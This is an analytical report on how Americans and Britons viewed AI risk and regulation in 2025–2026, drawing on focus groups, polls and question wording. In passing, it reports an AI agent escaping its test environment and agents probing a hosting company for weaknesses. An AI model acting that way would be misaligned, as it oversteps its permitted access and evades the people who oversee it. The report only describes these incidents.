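Concrete detail can also make catastrophe more believable when it describes systems escaping control. Engagious tested this almost by accident in dial tests, where people turn a dial while listening to a script to show which lines they like. The firm ran one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

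The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about future catastrophes. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Chong and Druckman's theory of framing would explain the difference if conservatives did not find these executives credible. Listeners might well wonder why the executives keep selling a technology they fear.

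In August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident in which an AI agent left its test environment. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible.

The two rounds differed in other ways, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed to persuade users because they didn't think it applied to them, with an argument that AI is dehumanising. Engagious reports no scores and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. An escape from a test environment is also much less serious than human extinction.

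Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that messages about extinction can't work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that films such as *The Terminator* make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. Engagious's August participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*, but still took the danger seriously. The short messages in the best-worst test may have failed partly because a sentence has no room for evidence. Nobody has yet used this kind of test on an extinction message that includes a real incident.

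People's policy views depended less on whether they believed in catastrophe. In July, participants supported all six proposals in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
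- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men feared that American limits would leave China free to carry on, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Engagious recommends that campaigners begin with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discuss the incident, future catastrophes, and finally the policies. That order would let a warning about extinction benefit from the themes that scored best in the 2025 test. But the focus groups did not compare it with any other order, so starting with the catastrophe might work just as well.

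### The case for optimism

The focus groups also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, written as the opposition's case. Participants did not believe many of its claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, and did not see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

This is a poor guide to how people respond to good news about AI in general. Engagious presents its findings as a case for safety rules, and a company trying to sell AI might have written a stronger positive script. Each script also gave only one side, and the firm does not report whether hearing one changed people's reactions to the other, so the test doesn't show how people respond to two-sided coverage.

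*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a survey of American voters about public figures' statements on AI. Lavish praise of AI had limited appeal, and calls for caution won much more agreement. Voters were still more likely to agree than disagree with the most popular positive statement, Altman's prediction that AI would improve lives enormously by speeding up science. Thirty-eight percent agreed, 18 percent disagreed, and more than two in five did neither.

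## People who see both good and harm, and what they want from government, early to mid-2026

Someone who absorbs both sides of a news story about AI's benefits and risks should expect AI to do some good and some harm. Several polls published in the first half of 2026 measured how many people held such mixed views, and some asked what those people wanted from government. None of the polls gave respondents a news story or recorded which stories they had seen, so the results can show which opinions go together but not whether news coverage produced them.

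### A mixed view and the wish for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 American adults, interviewed between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Seventeen percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, 42 percent expected a negative effect, and 32 percent expected an equal mix of both. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats.

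The full results, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), break down opinions on regulation by what people expected from AI.

| Expected effect of AI | People | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
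| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

Even among the most optimistic people, 43 percent thought the government had done too little, while 53 percent thought it had done about the right amount. But this group had only 84 people, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, and we can't be sure that most of them are content with the current rules.

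People who expected an equal mix of benefits and harms were 22 percentage points less likely to want more regulation than the "somewhat negative" group, with a margin of error of about 9 points. They were 10 points more likely to want it than the "somewhat positive" group, but that gap could be chance. A majority of those who expected an equal mix still wanted more regulation.

Party affiliation may explain part of this pattern, because Republicans were both more hopeful about AI and less keen on regulation. The published tables do not compare optimists and pessimists within each party, so they do not show how much it explains.

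The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July, along with 79 others. The later edition of its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 35 percent now expected an equal mix of good and harm, with almost no difference between the parties. Answers varied more with AI use. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 22 percent expected an equal mix, compared with 39 percent of light users and 37 percent of heavy users. Most non-users (54 percent) expected harm.

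Having heard more about AI did not predict a less negative outlook after the researchers accounted for AI use. This is weak evidence about news coverage, because people can hear a lot about AI from friends or at work, and the question did not distinguish between hearing good things and hearing bad things.

### Rating risk and benefit separately

"Equally positive and negative" is an ambiguous answer. People might choose it because they expect AI to cure cancer and destroy their profession, or because they expect it to change very little. People who chose other answers may also hold mixed views. In the spring survey, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, but only 17 percent expected its overall effect on the country to be positive. At least 39 percent of respondents therefore expected medical benefits without expecting AI to be good for the country on balance.

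Asking about risk and benefit in separate questions is a better method. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) did this in a University of Wisconsin–Madison web survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 86 percent rated AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75 percent rated it at least somewhat beneficial, with little difference between the parties.

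| At least somewhat… | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky for society | 85.2% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| Beneficial for society | 75.5% | 74.1% | 75.6% |

(The summary of the survey gives 84.2 percent for Republicans on benefits as well, but that appears to be their figure for risk, copied by mistake.)

The published results don't give the share of Americans who thought AI was both risky and beneficial, but we can calculate a range. 85.6 percent saw risk, so 14.4 percent did not. Even if all of that 14.4 percent saw a benefit, the rest of the 75 percent who saw a benefit, or 60.6 percent of Americans, must also have seen risk. Between about 61 and 75 percent of Americans therefore held both views.

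Most people seeing both good and harm in AI is consistent with the affect heuristic, under which people who see more risk see less benefit. If the two answers were unrelated, about 64 percent of people would have given both. Even if the answers were as strongly opposed as the totals for each allow, 61 percent would have. To test the heuristic, researchers would need to know how people's ratings of risk and benefit correlate.

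Much of the agreement on benefits was also lukewarm. Half of respondents chose "somewhat beneficial", the middle of five answers. For benefit, 26 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 49 percent for risk.

Most people did not want to stop AI. Sixty-one percent supported research involving it, but only 47 percent supported federal funding for that research. About 27 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and half disagreed. Eom and colleagues' published results do not cover regulation, so they can't confirm the Annenberg pattern.

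### Sorting people into groups

For *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, three engineers at Texas State University used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar sets of answers. They applied it to nine questions that 5,255 Americans had answered in a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024. Four groups emerged:

- **Concerned Pragmatists (43 percent)** were mostly "very concerned" about dangers such as job loss and misuse of personal data. Some 65 percent thought regulation had not gone far enough.
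- **Extreme Alarm (29 percent)** had the highest levels of concern.
- **Moderate Skeptics (18 percent)** were mostly "somewhat concerned". They were split on regulation, with 44 percent wanting more and 35 percent unsure.
- **AI Ambivalent (11 percent)** gave widely scattered answers and were the most evenly divided on regulation.

The label "AI Ambivalent" is misleading because many people in that group look like optimists. About 44 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, the highest share of any group, and around half had little or no concern about each danger. Six of the nine questions asked only about concerns and none asked people to rate AI's benefits, so the groups differ mainly in how worried people are. People who combine high hopes with strong fears therefore probably fell among the Concerned Pragmatists or even in Extreme Alarm.

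The number of groups is partly a matter of judgment too. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried, but they chose four because the improvements were getting smaller and a fifth group would have contained only 1.5 percent of the sample. One of the nine questions used to form the groups asked about regulation, so it is no surprise that they differ on it.

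On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, answers to questions about different dangers were associated with each other at 0.33 to 0.45, but with opinion on regulation at only 0.09 to 0.17. Some of the difference arises because the regulation question had three possible answers and the concern questions had five. But the difference also fits the experiments in which bad news changed beliefs about AI four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation.

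### How a question creates or hides a mixed view

The share of Americans with a mixed view seems to range from a fifth to three-quarters, depending on the survey.

| Survey | How people could express a mixed view | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Rate both risk and benefit at least "somewhat" | 61–75% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Choose "equally positive and negative" | 32% |
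| Fathom, 2025 | Say they were equally excited and concerned | 27% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Choose "totally neutral" | 19% |

Fathom (2025) reports that its figure had fallen from 34 percent a year earlier, and suggests that people were forming clearer opinions. The last row, from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), barely measures mixed views, because someone with strong hopes and strong fears is not "totally neutral" and would probably pick whichever feeling was slightly stronger. In that poll, 56 percent were counted as concerned and 18 percent as excited. The surveys also differed in their samples and subjects, so wording may not explain the whole range.

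Two well-known 2025 polls described in Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* gave even more contrasting impressions. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split 42 to 41 percent. Pew asked about feelings, and 50 percent were more concerned than excited, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Both results can be right, because a man may find his phone's translation app useful and still dread what AI will do to his children's job prospects. Most of the other 40 percent in Pew's poll probably said they were equally excited and concerned, and a headline reporting that concern beats excitement by five to one leaves them out.

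Second Raven then put the Ipsos question to 500 adults on 30 October 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of when they answered. Many had pictured ChatGPT or a similar tool, and others search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. It mattered more whose benefits and drawbacks they had considered.

| What people considered | Share of sample | More benefits | Not more benefits |
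|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Two-sided news stories are mostly about society, since they deal with cures for whole populations and threats to all of humanity. Reading one just before a poll could push people towards the second row. Second Raven's results make this plausible but don't establish it. People chose what to think about, and those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think of mass unemployment, or to mention it afterwards to justify their answer. A survey experiment could settle this by asking a random half of the sample to consider society first. Second Raven also promotes AI-run interviews, which gives it a reason to find fault with ordinary polls.

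Eom and colleagues' survey also suggests that people's answers depend on what "AI" means. Forty-nine percent of respondents gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, but only 40 percent gave one of those ratings to generative AI, which produces text and images. The description of AI that respondents read first mentioned military programs, law enforcement and machines replacing people, while the description of generative AI mentioned only creative work. The published scales also have slightly different labels, so the comparison is rough.

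Offering a middle answer can change a result just as much. In early March 2026, a Gallup poll found 71 percent of Americans opposed to AI data centres in their area and 27 percent in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg's survey, running at the same time, found only 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour, but it let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30 percent did. Among those who took a side, the gap in opposition falls from 22 points to 2, with 70 percent opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72 percent in Gallup's.

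### How popular a ban is depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), includes several questions that describe a ban in essentially the same words but offer different alternatives to it.

| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
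| New local data centres | Allow them, with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| New local data centres | Allow them, with safeguards on AI | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Required safeguards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points when people could choose safeguards instead. Support for banning more powerful AI until research shows it to be safe fell further, by 42 points, from 63 to 21 percent of voters. Campaigners for and against such a ban could therefore truthfully report very different levels of support from the same poll.

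Voters may not have changed their minds between questions. Someone who prefers a regulated data centre to none, but none to an unregulated one, will pick the ban when the only alternative is an unregulated data centre. The 57 percent therefore includes both people who don't want a data centre under any conditions and people who would accept a regulated one.

A survey that offered a longer list of policies found similarly low support for a ban. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that in June 2026, 17.7 percent of 1,000 adults chose a ban on the use of AI. The most popular policy, chosen by 39.9 percent, was to tax AI companies and data centres and share the money among all Americans, followed by free retraining.

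The institute's results need careful reading because it has an interest in them. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes it as favouring a cautious approach to deploying AI, and the institute's own staff wrote the questions. In 2023 the institute had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of the questions, and the results were similar. This gives some reassurance about the institute's online panel, but it doesn't test the effect of the wording, which YouGov left unchanged.

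The data centre questions favoured the safeguards option, which listed safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers, without mentioning any downside. Because the option combined measures against extinction-level harm with measures against everyday harm, we can't tell which of them attracted support. It also omitted electricity bills and pollution. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll in which the most appealing approach to new data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage.

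The questionnaire has no note about randomly assigning people to different versions of these questions, so the same voters seem to have answered all of them in order. Someone who had just rejected an unregulated data centre may have seen the regulated one as a reasonable compromise. If separate random groups had answered each version, the fall might have been smaller or larger than 19 points.

The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, overstates the result. It reports that the safeguards produced "majority support", but only 47 percent chose the regulated data centre over a ban, and Democrats split 44 to 44. It adds that more than 70 percent in each party would accept a regulated data centre, but the only alternative in that question was an unregulated one, so respondents could not refuse both.

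Some of the highest figures come from statements presented without an alternative. For example, 84 percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. This statement combines a belief about danger with a policy, and a person who doubted the danger might agree because they see no harm in Congress looking into it. The result is therefore poor evidence that 84 percent of voters expect a loss of control.

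Other questions gave one argument from supporters and one from critics, which makes them two-sided messages about policy, though not about AI's benefits and dangers as a whole. Majorities supported government oversight even after reading a brief counterargument, with 59 percent in favor of government testing of advanced models for national security risks and 71 percent in favor of compulsory safety tests before release. Because everyone read both arguments, the poll can't show how much the criticism reduced support.

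### AI's rank among national problems

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but few name AI when asked about the country's problems. Every month, Gallup (2026) asks a random sample to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. From January to July 2026, the share naming "advancement of computers/technology" never rose above 1 percent and was below half a percent in six of the seven months. In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration, and 11 percent each the cost of living and the economy in general.

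Some people who answered "unemployment" may have had AI in mind, but the share naming unemployment or jobs never exceeded 3 percent in those months. Even if all of them meant AI, it would remain far below immigration.

AI looks more important in surveys that give people a list of issues, since they don't have to think of it themselves. In early 2026 AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research (2026), though its importance had grown more in a year than that of any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported on the firm's polling under a line about AI being a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. That is compatible with a rank of 29th if those three issues ranked even lower. AI also ranked low in the five-country survey of 2025.

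In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in that November's elections, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and 65,000 of them think the government has done too little about AI. If only 1 percent of all voters choose a candidate mainly on that issue, a representative who blocks every AI bill risks losing at most 1,000 votes. If 12 percent vote mainly on immigration, she could lose 12,000 votes over that issue. Meanwhile, a company that would lose money under a new AI law has a strong reason to lobby her every week. Low salience weakens one of the main pressures on a reluctant politician, though Congress still passes many laws that few voters have heard of.

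Voters also give politicians little guidance on AI. People who say there is "too little" regulation could want more safety tests or more help for displaced workers. In Annenberg's spring survey, a third of people were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On regulating AI, 24 percent said "about the same," more than on any other issue, and voters who see little difference between the parties on AI have little reason to switch sides over it.

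Public opinion has shifted more on local data centres than on AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in June and July. All of the increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31 to 44 percent. Over the same months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI barely changed, from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly.

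People's feelings about data centres, a visible part of the industry, can therefore grow stronger without any change in what they think of AI as a whole. A planned data centre has a specific location, and its neighbours know which officials can stop it. Protesters rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. The survey can't show whether public opposition caused those pauses, or whether the news about them increased the opposition.

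## The warnings of September 2026 and what polls found afterwards

In the second week of September 2026, people inside the AI industry publicly warned that its products could kill everyone. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The *New York Times* covered the essay on 12 September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

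Some news items covered AI's benefits as well as these fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) began by noting that people could use AI for good or bad, and its summary included both optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. Landymore's article in the online magazine Futurism was much closer to a one-sided message, mentioning benefits only in a line about voters who wanted to keep building AI because of them.

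### What the polls asked

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after the *Times* report. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. These add up to 63 percent, which both Anadolu and Landymore rounded up to "about two-thirds". Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

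In the same poll, respondents had to choose between two statements. Forty-eight percent said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The first option combined two opinions, so neither option fitted people who wanted a pause but thought today's AI was far from good enough.

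Three other American polls followed within two weeks, besides the one by CBS.

| Poll | Date | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

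The first row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), whose headline mentions both benefits and concerns. Most respondents to the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted by web and telephone, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders, said his biggest concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. People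 clearly still worried about jobs after two weeks of news about human extinction. But respondents rated each priority separately, so none had to say which mattered more.

### Quinnipiac in full

Quinnipiac University asked the widest range of questions, and most of the answers below come from its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The answers about choosing between safety and innovation come from International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

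| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| The greater concern | Humans using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33%, neither 2%, no opinion 12% |
| AI in day-to-day life | More harm than good 53%, more good than harm 34%, no opinion 13% |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
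| National guardrails for AI | Very important 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not at all 4% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Safety or staying at the forefront of innovation | Safety 81%, innovation 14% |
| What American AI companies should do | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, other answers 23% |

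The second row shows that many people who were concerned about human survival were not mainly concerned about machines escaping control. Since 73 percent were concerned about survival and only 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents, at least 40 percent of Americans were concerned about survival without picking agents as the greater danger. They may have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or a government with AI weapons. The question also doesn't distinguish extinction-level harm from everyday harm, because "harm to humanity" by people could mean a pandemic or widespread fake news.

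The 86 percent support for safety standards is more informative than most poll results on regulation because the question mentioned a drawback, slower progress. Only 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least 9 percent would accept slower progress as a side effect of safety rules but did not choose it as a goal. The question didn't mention other possible drawbacks, such as falling behind China. Support for standards was already high in June, when the AI Policy Institute found that voters chose mandatory standards whenever a question offered them.

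In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent of respondents supported a stop, while 48 percent in Politico's supported a pause. Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown instead, and support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives offered, as the AI Policy Institute's questions about bans showed.

Distrust of AI companies did not stop people from believing their warnings. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, yet in Politico's poll about half thought that leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and only 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. A warning can be more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Some people may distrust these executives because they believe them, and so see them as building something they think could kill everyone.

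### Which judgments rose

One poll taken after the warnings can't show that opinion changed, however high its numbers, so the table compares the September answers with earlier ones. Landymore's headline says that most Americans are "now terrified", but the poll doesn't show that this is new, and Politico asked about the size of a risk, not about terror.

| Judgment | Before | September 2026 | Same wording? |
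|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% | Yes |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% | Yes |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% | Yes |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February 2026), 71% (May 2026) | 64% | No |

The first row is the best test because the same pollster asked the question twice, six months apart. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Opinion therefore worsened a great deal in the year before March, then levelled off despite the warnings.

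Pollsters reached 1,397 adults by telephone in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3.

The affect heuristic implies that news about extinction should also make people expect more harm in their daily lives, while the distraction hypothesis predicts that they will expect less. Neither effect appeared, but a small effect in either direction could have gone undetected, or the two could have cancelled out.

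The last row of the table needs more care because three different organisations asked about AI's pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February, but 16 percent were not sure. Among those who took a position, the share was 75 percent. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, with hardly anyone undecided. AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September, on a question that almost everyone answered, which is lower than both YouGov's figure and Pew's 75 percent. Differences between the pollsters' methods could hide a small rise, but these figures show no sign of a large one.

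A poll's release date can mislead readers about what influenced the answers. Chapman University published its annual survey of Americans' fears on 20 October but had collected the answers in the spring, as Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) points out. The September warnings therefore could not have caused AI's first appearance in the survey's top ten. Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. The survey also found more hope than fear about technology that could produce clean energy or help people live longer, so mixed feelings were common before the warnings as well.

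### Liberals changed, conservatives did not

The clearest rise in the table is among liberals. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The scientists' statement on extinction came out the next month. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, the figure was 43 percent. The statement may have changed American opinion in the first few weeks, but it left no lasting rise in this measure.

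YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that liberals and conservatives had diverged by September 2026. Concern among liberals had risen by 19 points since 2023, while concern among conservatives hadn't changed. The rise among liberals is far too large to be due to chance. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 8 points.

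The timing is much less clear. YouGov had the article online by 15 September, three days after the *Times* covered Amodei's essay, so some or all of the interviews may have taken place before that coverage. The only two figures are from 2023 and 2026, so the rise could have happened at any time between them.

In August 2023, 75 percent of Democratic voters and 78 percent of Republican voters thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In September 2026 the parties differed more, though the size of the gap depended on the question. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Politico's, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Landymore notes that the 17 percent who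 were "almost certain" came equally from both groups of voters.

Conservatives may not believe the executives who give the warnings, as the July focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) suggested. People also take cues from politicians they support, and Trump dismissed the danger. Liberals who dislike him may have grown more suspicious of AI because he promotes it. If so, much of the rise would be due to Trump and little to news about the technology.

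### Britain

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings, but British unease was already growing. By 12 September, Ipsos (2026) had released a preview of a survey that found anxiety about technology at a record high. Its respondents can't have been reacting to an essay that newspapers were only just reporting.

Britain had seen a similar jump once before. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who considered AI a top threat to human survival. The rise came around the time of the 2023 statement, but ChatGPT had also become famous in the same months. The American figure for concern slipped slightly that year, though that tracker measured how worried people were, while the British one measured whether they ranked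 AI among the top threats.

By October, extinction was not the main theme of British polls. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people said they weren't fans of the big AI companies. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people worried especially about the everyday matters of privacy and trust, and that half still used AI every week.

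### Did the coverage cause the rise?

There is little evidence that public fear began rising in September, as it should have if that month's coverage frightened people. Several measures had already worsened. In June 2025, YouGov reported that Americans had become more likely to expect AI to harm society. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 percent in the year before the warnings. Direct experience of AI may have contributed as well as news. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026.

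How large the rise looks also depends on the baseline. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such polls, lists a January 2023 Monmouth University survey in which 55 percent of 805 people worried about an existential threat from AI. Quinnipiac's 73 percent is 18 points higher than that, but it is no higher than the August 2023 poll, in which three-quarters of both parties said AI could threaten the human race.

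Differences in question wording can produce gaps this large. In 2023, roughly 75 percent of voters said AI *could* someday pose a threat, while fewer than half of adults were concerned that it *will* cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is closer to the first wording and is easy to agree with, because a person needs only to think a threat is possible and dislike the idea.

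If concern rose in those weeks, other events might have caused it. The Pakistani news site that carried Anadolu's report also ran a story that day on how OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its results with a reference to warnings about rogue AI agents, which could remind readers of such incidents as easily as of Amodei's essay. Readers may also find a real break-in more alarming than an executive's prediction. Candidates in the midterm elections were also arguing about data centres, which gave many voters a local reason to dislike the industry.

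The public learned of all these events through the news, so news coverage as a whole may have changed opinion even if the warnings didn't. But that is a weaker claim, and we can infer little from it about the effect of any particular kind of article. None of the polls randomly assigned people to read two-sided coverage or a one-sided warning.

Polls that interview different people each time can also miss changes of opinion that offset each other. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 become concerned about AI in September, and another 180 stop being concerned because they are tired of the subject. Two such polls would show a rise of 2 points, although 380 people had changed their minds. A panel that interviews the same people each time would detect those changes, but interviews for the panel in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) ended on 19 July, eight weeks before the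 warnings.

### Why 73 percent concerned is not a 73 percent chance

A percentage of people and a probability look alike in a headline. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 73 are concerned about extinction, and each puts its chance at 2 percent. In a second town of 100, only 20 are concerned, but each puts the chance at 50 percent. If everyone else puts it at zero, the average estimate is about 1.5 percent in the first town and 10 percent in the second, even though the first has far more concerned people.

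People can sensibly be very concerned about a small risk. Parents worry about a 1 percent risk to a child, and human extinction would kill every child. In the 2026 polls, percentages fell quickly as the questions moved from how concerned people were towards how likely they thought extinction was.

| Answer | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September |
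| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September |
| Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June |
| "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, September |

The third row comes from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The poll took place before the warnings, so part of the difference between its results and the September figures could be a real change in opinion.

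Even answers about likelihood aren't careful estimates. In an earlier survey about nine possible causes of extinction, YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said the same about nuclear weapons and 62 percent about an act of God. At least 32 percent must therefore have said it about both, although humanity can be wiped out only once. Respondents seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean roughly that they can imagine it happening.

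For the same reason, the September polls don't contradict the 2024 experiments, in which Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated extinction as much less likely than everyday harms. Someone who rated its likelihood 3 out of 10 in 2024 could tell Quinnipiac in 2026 that they were somewhat concerned without having changed their mind. In a YouGov poll (2024), 44 percent were not very or not at all concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 25 percent in Quinnipiac's poll. The gap suggests that concern has risen somewhat, but Quinnipiac's milder wording could explain much of the difference. Nobody has repeated the 2024 ratings since the warnings, so people may still consider extinction much less likely than job loss or fake news.

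Jain's poll also shows that believing extinction is likely may have little effect on a person's priorities. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else.
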